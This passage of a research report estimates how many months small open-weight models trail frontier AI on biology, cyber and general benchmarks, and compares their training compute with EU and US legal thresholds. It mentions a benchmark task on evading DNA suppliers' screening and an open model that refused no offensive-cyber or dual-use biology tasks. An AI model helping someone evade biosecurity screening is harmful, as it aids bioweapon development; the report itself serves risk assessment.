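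These results suggest that gpt-oss-20b would also have scored below o3, but they do not show by how much. The two gpt-oss sizes are less than a point apart in mathematics and 15 points apart on health conversations, so the gap on protocol questions could be small or large. The gap to o3 could also be small just because o3 gets most of the questions wrong, which would limit how many points behind a much weaker model could be.

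### OpenAI's release decision

The first of the two questions on which OpenAI based its decision was whether gpt-oss-120b could reach the "High" level of the company's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach it, even in modified form. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology a month earlier.

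OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models substantially more capable in hazardous biology. It at first compared its model mainly with R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, and in OpenAI's follow-up tests they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that no open model was consistently the best in biology and that its release would add little to what open models could already do.

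Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second argument. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last open one, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any large step. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute capability as well. They also write that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace.

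Wallace and colleagues' tests are a stronger basis for the first conclusion than developers usually provide, because they estimate the model's best performance as well as its behaviour on release. That estimate may still be too low, because the team had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. They also note that many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge that their methods would not have added.

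### Open-weight models in SecureBio's 2026 tests

In April 2026, SecureBio compared the refusal-corrected scores of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with those of leading closed and open-weight models. The table shows the scores of GPT-5.5 and the models that beat it.

| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Models with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular biology methods | 56.2% | Opus 4 |
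| Human pathogens | 64.7% | Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| Rare specialist knowledge, written answers | 53.2% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

All the models in the last column are closed, so every open-weight model in the comparison, whatever its size, scored below GPT-5.5 on all four tests. GPT-5.5's scores are therefore also an upper limit for small open models of early 2026, whose actual scores could be far lower.

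### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it has 750 billion parameters, almost 19 times this report's limit for a small model.

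The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch reporting. The article describes the two fields together, and the gap may differ between them. CAISI also found different gaps for different capabilities. It rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Concordia AI's earlier comparison found that biology was the main field in which open models were notably weaker.

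GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology (biology that can be used for good or harm), while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark with it. The open model may therefore be more useful than a more capable closed one to someone who wants help with such tasks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly said that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

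A small model released at the same time as GLM-5.2 was probably at least as far behind the frontier on the same tasks as GLM-5.2 was, and perhaps much further.

### Aviary: an 8-billion model trained for particular tasks

The main counter-example comes from FutureHouse, which created LAB-Bench. In *Aviary* (2024), Narayanan, Braza and colleagues trained agents built on Llama 3.1 8B to do particular kinds of biology research task. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search or a calculation, and uses the result to decide what to do next.

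They built a separate software environment for each kind of task. In one, the agent used tools for handling DNA sequences to answer the SeqQA questions from LAB-Bench. In another, it searched scientific papers, collected relevant passages and answered questions from LitQA2, the benchmark's literature part. The training had three main elements:

1. The model first learned from examples of successful work on the tasks.
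2. It then attempted more tasks itself, and the researchers trained it further on its successful attempts.
3. At test time, the agent could answer the same question many times, and the researchers took the most common answer.

On multiple tasks, the resulting agents matched or beat both human experts and agents built on frontier models of the time, at up to 100 times lower inference cost. Inference cost covers running the model but not training it.

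This result is striking because, without tools, Llama 3.1 8B scored about half as high as experts on LitQA2 in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, and did even worse relative to experts on SeqQA. Scores without tools can therefore greatly understate what someone could achieve with a small model on a well-defined task.

The tools account for part of the improvement. A program can search a DNA sequence without error, so the model only needs to choose the right operation and use its output. In the literature tasks, the agent can look up facts in papers instead of having to remember them. Tools make up for the main weakness of small models, their limited stored knowledge, but only when the answer is in the available papers or software can calculate it.

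The small model was also a specialist. Narayanan and colleagues had trained it on the kinds of question used in the test, whereas the frontier models had no comparable training. With similar training, a frontier model might have regained its lead.

Success on SeqQA is weak evidence of success on other biology tasks. SeqQA questions have definite answers that a program can check, so the researchers could automatically select which attempts to learn from. Troubleshooting answers can't be checked this way, because an experiment can fail for many reasons and confirming the right one may take days in a laboratory. OpenAI's results are consistent with this difference. Its modified gpt-oss-120b scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, even though it was far larger than the Aviary agents and OpenAI had tuned it for biology. Taking the most common of several answers did not improve its performance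 on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting.

Aviary shows that a small model can match a frontier model on a narrow research task if someone prepares it for that task. It is still unclear how many of the steps needed for misuse are narrow, well documented and easy to check.

### ABC-Bench: agents on practical laboratory tasks

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* (2026) describes three tasks from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) that combine biology with programming. One involves designing pieces of DNA that can be joined together, another tests resistance to the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and the third involves writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The human comparison group were PhD biologists with at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding experience.

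Every model that SecureBio tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the design task in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same on the robot task. Both tasks have extensive public documentation. The models did worse on the task involving suppliers' checks, which has no published method and requires more original thinking.

Beating the median expert may mean less here than it seems. All three tasks involve programming, where the experts were most consistently behind. Individual experts also varied widely, which SecureBio attributes partly to differences in motivation. The experts were most competitive on the task with no published method, which SecureBio considers more relevant to biosecurity.

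SecureBio also checked whether success on the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. In June 2025, it had o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, write the program for a real robot. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the equipment and passed on any error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA.

o4-mini provides a link to open models. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as o4-mini on both general and biology benchmarks. Two months after the robot experiment, anyone could thus download a model of roughly similar measured ability, though not one that could have used the photographs. Small models were further away, as their wide gap to o4-mini on SeqQA suggests.

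SecureBio's account of ABC-Bench names only closed models. The closest result for an open model is SecureBio's assessment of gpt-oss-120b, which included similar agent tasks and placed the model below o3 overall. Like Aviary's tasks, the robot and design tasks are well documented and easy to check, so a small model trained for them might do well. Aviary's scores alone are not enough to establish this, because its agents learned different tasks with different tools.

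Refusals make agent tests especially hard to compare. In its April 2026 assessment, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused at least part of the task on suppliers' checks in 23% of attempts, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On a separate set of nine protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that few complete attempts remained.

ABC-Bench covers only a small part of what someone would need to do to cause harm, and SecureBio does not conclude that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop. High scores also do not necessarily mean that a model helps beginners. In a randomized laboratory trial published in 2026, novices with access to language models were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of tasks than novices who had only the internet.

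## Estimating the lag in months

In September 2024, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, matching Claude 3 Opus's score from 6.6 months earlier. At other scores on the same test, small open models lagged by 3 to 10 months, and on one biology test the best of them took two years to match GPT-4. A lag in months therefore means little without the test, the score and the size of the model.

### Calculating the lag at a given score

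The lag at a score s is

lag(s) = release date of the first small open model to score at least s − release date of the first frontier model to score at least s.

For a score of 47% on GPQA Diamond, the dates are 17 September 2024 and 29 February 2024. They are 201 days apart, or 6.6 months at an average of 30.4 days per month. The table repeats the calculation for other scores, using data that Epoch AI compiled in August 2025.

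| GPQA Diamond | First frontier model | First small open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | GPT-4 preview, 6 November 2023 | Qwen2.5 32B, 17 September 2024 | 10.4 |
| 47% | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B, 17 September 2024 | 6.6 |
| 54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 28 November 2024 | 5.3 |
| 62% | o1-mini (high), 12 September 2024 | R1 distillation, Qwen 32B, 22 January 2025 | 4.3 |
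| 66% | o1, 5 December 2024 | EXAONE Deep 32B, 19 March 2025 | 3.4 |
| 74% | o1, 5 December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 15 July 2025 | 7.3 |
| 75% | o1, 5 December 2024 | none by 5 August 2025 | more than 8 |

The lag was shortest in early 2025, when DeepSeek, Alibaba and the South Korean company LG released small reasoning models soon after OpenAI's first reasoning models. It then grew again. The gap in the last row is still open, so its final length is unknown. Leaving such gaps out of an average makes small models appear to catch up faster than they do.

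Alibaba reports a score of 86% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which gives a rough, more recent estimate of the lag. The first model above that score in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, which scored 87% in July 2025, about nine months before Alibaba's release. Alibaba's figure may be too high, which would make the true lag longer. The lag would be shorter if another small model reached 86% before April 2026.

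The same small model can have different lags on different tests. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation had a lag of 8.3 months on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 74%, and 4.3 months on GPQA Diamond. It scored about the same as o1-mini on both tests. But GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, had already reached 74% on MMLU-Pro on 13 May 2024, four months before o1-mini came out, while it scored only 49% on GPQA Diamond. The lag was shorter on the test where reasoning training had only recently raised the frontier.

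A small change in the chosen score can also change the lag by months. At 79.8% on MMLU-Pro, the lag is 4.8 months, from o1 to Qwen3 32B. At 80%, Qwen3 32B no longer qualifies, so the next small model is EXAONE 4.0 32B and the lag is 7.3 months.

### The effect of the size limit

Smaller models take longer to catch up. In Epoch AI's data, the first model of about 8 billion parameters to reach 62% on GPQA Diamond was LG's EXAONE Deep 7.8B, released on 19 March 2025, 6.2 months after o1-mini. By DeepSeek's own figures, the first models of that size to reach 47% were its distillations with 7 and 8 billion parameters, released in January 2025, 10.8 months after Claude 3 Opus. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached that score 6.6 months after Claude 3 Opus.

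The meaning of "one consumer card" has also changed. For the period when the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, Epoch AI counted only models with up to 28 billion parameters. It raised the limit to 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which NVIDIA launched in January 2025. Under the 28 billion limit, Qwen2.5 32B was too large for a consumer card when Alibaba released it. The first model within that limit to reach 47% was Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, in December 2024. Applying the older limit therefore raises the lag from 6.6 to 9.4 months.

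### Sampling error

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and another 198 of the same kind would give somewhat different scores. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 198) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points for a model that scores 62%. A result of 59% or 65% on a new set of questions would be unremarkable. Running the model many times on the same questions does not remove this error, because the choice of questions stays the same.

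A much smaller error than that can change the matching date. If o1-mini had answered two fewer questions correctly and scored 61%, o1 would have been the first frontier model in the data to reach 62%, and the lag would fall from 4.3 months to 1.6. If instead the distillation had scored 61%, the first small model to reach 62% would have been s1.1-32B in February 2025, and the lag would rise to 5.0 months.

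A simple conversion gives the typical size of the problem:

error in months ≈ error in percentage points / points that the frontier gains per month.

The frontier score on GPQA Diamond rose from 31% in June 2023 to 85% in August 2025, an average of 2.1 points a month. At that rate, an error of 3.4 points corresponds to about 1.6 months. The error can be larger when comparing two models, since both scores are uncertain, although some of it cancels out because both models answer the same questions.

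GPQA Diamond has only about 20 biology questions, too few to estimate the lag. On those alone, the standard error at a score of 62% is about 11 points, equivalent to five months at the same rate.

### Saturation and the choice of frontier model

More questions do little to make the lag estimate more precise when frontier scores are barely rising. WMDP-Bio's larger set keeps the standard error to about 1.1 points, but the best frontier score in the earlier table rose by only 6.1 points in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o4-mini. At that rate of 0.24 points a month, an error of 1.1 points corresponds to about four and a half months, almost three times as much as on GPQA Diamond.

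The answer options also compress the differences between models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues tested several small models on the full WMDP-Bio set, its robust subset and a version that does not list the options. Two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B, were 2.3 points apart on the full set, 3.1 points apart on the robust subset and 6.9 points apart without the options. Frontier models have no scores on the robust subset or the version without options, so these results can't be used to estimate the lag, but they show that differences between models can be larger than the differences in their standard scores.

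GPQA Diamond has reached the same state since 2025. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the large open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on it and Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, each with a standard error of 2.0 points. Those scores don't distinguish the two models, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

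Measuring the lag from the first frontier model to reach a score, instead of the most recent one with a similar score, partly avoids this problem. The choice also matters on an unsaturated test. Qwen2.5 32B scored two points below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which is within sampling error. Treating those scores as a match would give a lag of 4.2 months, compared with 6.6 months when measured from Claude 3 Opus.

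Missing models cause a similar error. OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini, but Epoch AI's table leaves it out. If o1-preview scored at least 66%, the lag at that score was 6.2 months, not 3.4. Some of the apparent narrowing in early 2025 may come from this omission.

### Epoch AI's estimate for one consumer card

Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag is 6 to 12 months. For each measure, it fitted one straight line to the scores of the leading small open models and another to those of the leading frontier models, then averaged the time gap between the lines. This method uses all the leading models instead of a single pair, so one lucky score has less effect on the estimate.

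| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 |

The Artificial Analysis index includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the first three measures overlap and count as fewer than three independent confirmations. LM Arena users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's rating. Small models gained 125 rating points a year there and frontier models gained 80, so the average lag over the whole period does not describe the lag at the end.

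The sources of the scores could also bias the result. Most of the small models' GPQA scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the frontier scores come from Epoch AI's own tests. Epoch AI used developers' figures only where it had nothing better. It also left out some small models that had no published score, and one of them could have been the first to reach some level.

Tuning to benchmarks probably makes the measured lag too short. A developer can train a small model on material that closely resembles a popular test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI therefore expects the lag in everyday use to be somewhat longer. The 12.4-month lag on LM Arena fits that expectation, but users may also reward style and length, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

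As of late October 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models had no newer estimate for consumer cards. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active parameters, at 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025. That puts the small model about 10 months behind, within the 2025 range.

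The lag estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI's interval for the small model runs from 141.0 to 151.4. At the lower end, OpenAI's o3-mini had been ahead of it since January 2025, and the lag would be about 13 months. At the upper end, the first frontier model ahead of it would be Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the lag would be 3 months. The intervals of different models probably move together, so the true uncertainty is smaller, but a single index value is not enough to show whether the lag has changed since 2025.

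### Open models of any size

The estimated lag is shorter when open models of any size are counted, because the best of them are far too large for a home computer. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3 months on the ECI. In May 2026, it found a lag of 4 months for the period since January, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than before. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on individual tests, was much less precise, at 5 to 22 months.

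The gap was 7 index points in the first ECI estimate and 8 in the second. Because Epoch AI recalculates the scale as it adds tests and models, the lag in months is easier to compare between editions than the gap in points. For example, o3's score moved from 144 to 147 between the two editions.

Other testers disagree about the newest models. In an evaluation from April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of 6 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, using the same first-to-reach definition as the calculations above. It also reports that the best closed model of June 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. The 3.4-month lag measures how long after a closed model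 GLM-5.2 reached the same ability, so it does not predict when an open model will reach 60.

These figures set a minimum for the lag of small open models on the same test and at the same score, because small open models are a subset of all open models. Subtracting the figures from the small-model estimate would not show how much of the lag is due to small size, since the tests and periods differ.

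### Private and public tests

A private test keeps its questions out of public view, so developers cannot train on them directly. On eight private benchmarks, open models of any size trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months in 2026, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks. Each lag is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score. The scores compared on each benchmark were usually five points apart, which gave about 110 measurements. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

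The obvious explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. They may also fail to remove public questions from their training text. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. Based on standard benchmarks, Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have seen.

Part of the difference may have other causes. The private tests cover other skills, mainly advanced mathematics, puzzles, programming and long tasks, and open models might be weaker at those even if every question were public. Testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setup can lower a model's score. Some private tests were also not equally private for everyone, since OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The hosting and access problems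 would both make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

None of the 17 benchmarks is a biology test, though GPQA Diamond and MMLU include biology questions. If the ratio between lags on private and public tests also held for small models, Epoch AI's 7.4-month lag on GPQA Diamond would correspond to about 13 months on a private test of similar difficulty. Nobody seems to have measured that ratio for small models, and Epoch AI's warning suggests it could be larger for them.

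### Cybersecurity as a comparison

Cybersecurity has the most detailed evidence on hazardous capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimates that recent large open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long one, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was new. AISI gives the long tasks less weight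 because it has fewer of them and because a model with the necessary cyber skills may still stall if it cannot sustain a plan.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in October 2026, when the newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on a cyber version of Epoch's index. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about 7 months behind. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a "few months" behind in cybersecurity and biology, which is in line with these figures.

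AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. One reason for caution in biology is that a program can check whether a simulated cyberattack worked, but not whether most laboratory advice is right. The longer lag on longer tasks is more likely to apply to biology, since it also appeared in SecureBio's assessment of gpt-oss-120b.

### A range for biology

A search found no published estimate of how far small open models lag behind the frontier in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around 4 months ahead of open-weight ones, but that figure is not specific to small models and is the same as Epoch AI's general estimate. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index could provide a better estimate if it included small models.

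The table is this report's own calculation from the scores in the earlier sections. "At least" means that an older frontier model may have reached the score first, or that no small model had reached it by the end of the data.

| Test and score | Models of 20 to 40 billion parameters | Models of about 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA without tools, 38% (GPT-4o, November 2024) | at least 3.5 months | at least 5 months |
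| HealthBench, level of o1 (December 2024) | about 8 months | no score |
| WMDP-Bio, 82% (GPT-4, March 2023) | 24 months | more than 25 months |
| WMDP-Bio, 83% (Qwen3 32B, April 2025) | 9 to 25 months | not reached by April 2025 |
| Protocol troubleshooting, level of o3 (April 2025) | probably more than 3.6 months | no score |
| Virology Capabilities Test | no score | no score |

The 24-month lag on WMDP-Bio is the time between GPT-4 and QwQ-32B, the first small model in the data to score higher. But Qwen2.5 32B came within a point of GPT-4 after 18 months, and different testers measured those two models in different ways, so a lag of 18 months fits the data equally well.

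Qwen3 32B scored 83.4% on WMDP-Bio in April 2025. It is unknown when a frontier model first reached that score, because most frontier models of 2023 and 2024 have no WMDP-Bio score. It happened after the release of GPT-4, which scored lower, and no later than July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model that scored 85.1%. The lag is therefore between 9 and 25 months. The lower figure is better supported, because the same tester measured both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 405B.

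WMDP-Bio gives longer lags than the general tests partly because GPT-4 already scored near the top. Yi-34B came within 5.3 points of GPT-4 in eight months, and small models then took another 16 months to close the remaining gap. The long lag therefore reflects a small difference in score and may have little practical importance. Still, it agrees with the finding that reasoning training, which quickly closed the gap on GPQA Diamond, adds little on a test of stored knowledge.

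The lower values come from tasks that depend more on reasoning or writing. HealthBench is only loosely related to hazardous biology. The SeqQA figures are minimums, because GPT-4o was not the strongest frontier model of late 2024 and no older model has a comparable score. The troubleshooting figure is based on the larger gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released 3.6 months after o3 and which mostly scored below o3. The figure also assumes that no small model of the time did better.

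The scores suggest that small models near the upper size limit lag the frontier by about 8 months to 2 years. The lag is shortest for reasoning and written answers and longest for recall of specialised facts. For models of about 8 billion parameters, the lag on WMDP-Bio was more than two years. Special training can remove the lag on a narrow task, as it did for FutureHouse's Aviary agents on SeqQA in 2024. For troubleshooting, the scores support a minimum lag but no maximum.

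All the small-model scores behind this range date from 2025 or earlier. The newest biology comparison is *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out the results of biomedical studies published after their training data ends. The small Qwen3.8 27B passed 24% of the 25 tasks from memory alone, the same share as OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna. It passed 56% when given the studies' data and software tools, compared with 75% for GPT-6 Luna and 93% to 95% for the three other closed models. These results show a wide gap in biological data analysis at the end of 2026, but they can't be used to estimate a lag in months because they include no older frontier models.

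The Virology Capabilities Test would allow a much better estimate, since its frontier scores are well dated and still far from the maximum. If the first small model to match o3's April 2025 score were released in December 2026, the lag would be 20 months. If that model matched the 52.0% that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.5 a year after o3, the lag would be 8 months.

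## Small models' training compute against legal thresholds

Qwen3 32B, the small model with the highest WMDP-Bio score in the Shanghai lab's tests, took about 7.1 × 10^24 operations to train. That is 71% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and 7% of the 10^26 threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Most other small models are much further below both thresholds. Distillation after pre-training adds less than 1% to a small model's total, unless the law also counts the compute used to train the teacher.

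### Training compute of small models and their teachers

The table uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token, with the active parameter count for mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | | | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 6% |
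| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 3 billion | 45 trillion (assumed) | 0.8 to 2.4 × 10^24 | 8% to 24% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |
| **Large teachers** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
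| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |

The row for Inkling 2 Mini is the least certain. The estimate is based on the assumption that Thinking Machines Lab trained the model on as many tokens as the much larger Inkling. The upper figure applies if the published active parameter count includes the model's repeated layers only once. Qwen4-35B-A3B also activates 3 billion parameters, so the same assumption gives it about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

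OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If those estimates are right, Qwen3 32B reached GPT-4's level on WMDP-Bio with about a third of the compute. GPT-4 would be above the EU threshold and Qwen3 32B below it.

A small model can still reach the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations if it is trained on enough data. A dense model with 40 billion parameters would reach it after 42 trillion tokens, fewer than the 45 trillion used to train the large Inkling. The dense Qwen3.8-27B would reach it after 62 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 560 trillion, more than 15 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Whether a future small model crosses the threshold therefore depends largely on whether it is dense.

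### The compute that distillation adds

DeepSeek's 804,745 training examples, at an average of 5,355 tokens, come to about 4.3 billion tokens. For the student built on Qwen2.5 32B, three passes over these examples take

6 × (33 × 10^9) × 3 × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is 0.07% of the compute that Alibaba had used to train Qwen2.5 32B, but the distillation raised the model's GPQA Diamond score by 12.6 points.

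The teacher also had to write the examples. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so the factor is two instead of six. If the teacher wrote all 4.3 billion tokens, that took

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

DeepSeek discarded wrong and badly written solutions, so the true figure is higher. Even if the teacher generated ten solutions for each one that DeepSeek kept, generating solutions and training would together take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.16% of the compute used in the original training.

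Other kinds of post-training also add little compute. Alibaba used 1,800 GPU hours to train a model to match its teacher models' probabilities. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.15% of Qwen3 8B's pre-training compute. The 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning in the same comparison equal 1.5%. Both figures are probably overestimates, since chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text. The s1-32B experiment used 16 chips for 26 minutes, or only about 10^19 FLOP.

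### Adding the teacher's own training

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, which adds at most 2 × 10^23 FLOP if each GPU hour delivered the same compute as in pre-training. R1, the teacher model, therefore took less than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The next table shows what would happen if a law added all of the teachers' training compute to the student's.

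| Student | Its own training | With its teachers' training | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 | no |
| R1 distillation, Qwen 32B | 3.6 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 | no |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | yes |

The R1 distillations would stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 even then. Qwen3 8B would cross it, but only when the compute of both its teachers, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, is included.

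The result also depends on how many earlier models the count includes. Earlier Qwen2.5 models generated part of the text used to pre-train all of these Qwen3 models, so a complete count would include their training compute too. Outsiders often cannot do the calculation when the teacher model is closed. Google, for example, has not published the training compute of Gemini Flash Thinking, which generated the solutions used to train s1-32B.

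### What the laws count

The table gives each law's compute threshold and whether its definition covers the teacher's training, fine-tuning and distillation.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Counts the teacher's training? | Counts fine-tuning? | Names distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | not mentioned, but generating synthetic data counts | yes | no |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | not mentioned | yes | no |
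| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | not mentioned | yes | no, removed in 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | not mentioned | yes | no |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | not mentioned | not mentioned | no |

All four laws in force or soon to take effect count fine-tuning compute, but it adds too little to the total to push any of these small models over a threshold. Including the compute used to train the teacher model could do so, but none of the four definitions mentions it.

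### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models and comply with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks.

A model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the current text as amended up to July 2026. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model should not count as a systemic risk.

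Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, explains that "cumulative" computation includes computation used for activities intended to make a model more capable before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is material that a model has generated, which includes a teacher model's worked solutions. The recital therefore covers the computation used to write those solutions, but it does not mention the much larger amount used earlier to train the teacher. The natural reading is that the teacher's training does not count.

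Counting the generation of synthetic data matters most where it forms a large part of pre-training. If a dense model with 72 billion parameters, the size of the largest Qwen2.5 model, writes a trillion tokens, that takes

2 × (72 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Alibaba's training data for Qwen3 included trillions of synthetic tokens from Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. Counting the compute used to generate them would bring Qwen3 32B up to 10^25 floating-point operations if about 20 trillion tokens, more than half of its training data, came from the largest Qwen2.5 model. Qwen3 32B therefore probably stays below the threshold even when this compute is included. Recital 111 does not explain how to divide the compute when several models are trained on the same synthetic data, as the eight Qwen3 models were.

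Under the annex to the Commission's guidelines, a provider may estimate training compute by any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, according to Mayer Brown (2025). It can base the estimate on chip usage or on the model's architecture, and the six-operations rule is a simple version of the architecture method. If Qwen3 32B's true figure were 30% above the estimate in the table, it would be 9.2 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

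### Designation below 10^25

A model below the threshold can still belong to the higher level. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of higher-level models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A model can also qualify through its capabilities without being designated, and benchmarks are one way to assess those capabilities under the article.

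The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act before it designates a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. Small models have few parameters and usually use less training compute. They could rank much higher on later criteria, such as benchmark results and the number of users.

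The Commission probably would not designate a model on capability alone because of a good score on a biology test. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the model must match or exceed "the most advanced models", a standard that the Commission can interpret broadly and that will change over time. A small model that reaches the frontier score from a year ago does not match today's most advanced models. It might still be designated for its impact, for example if very many people used it.

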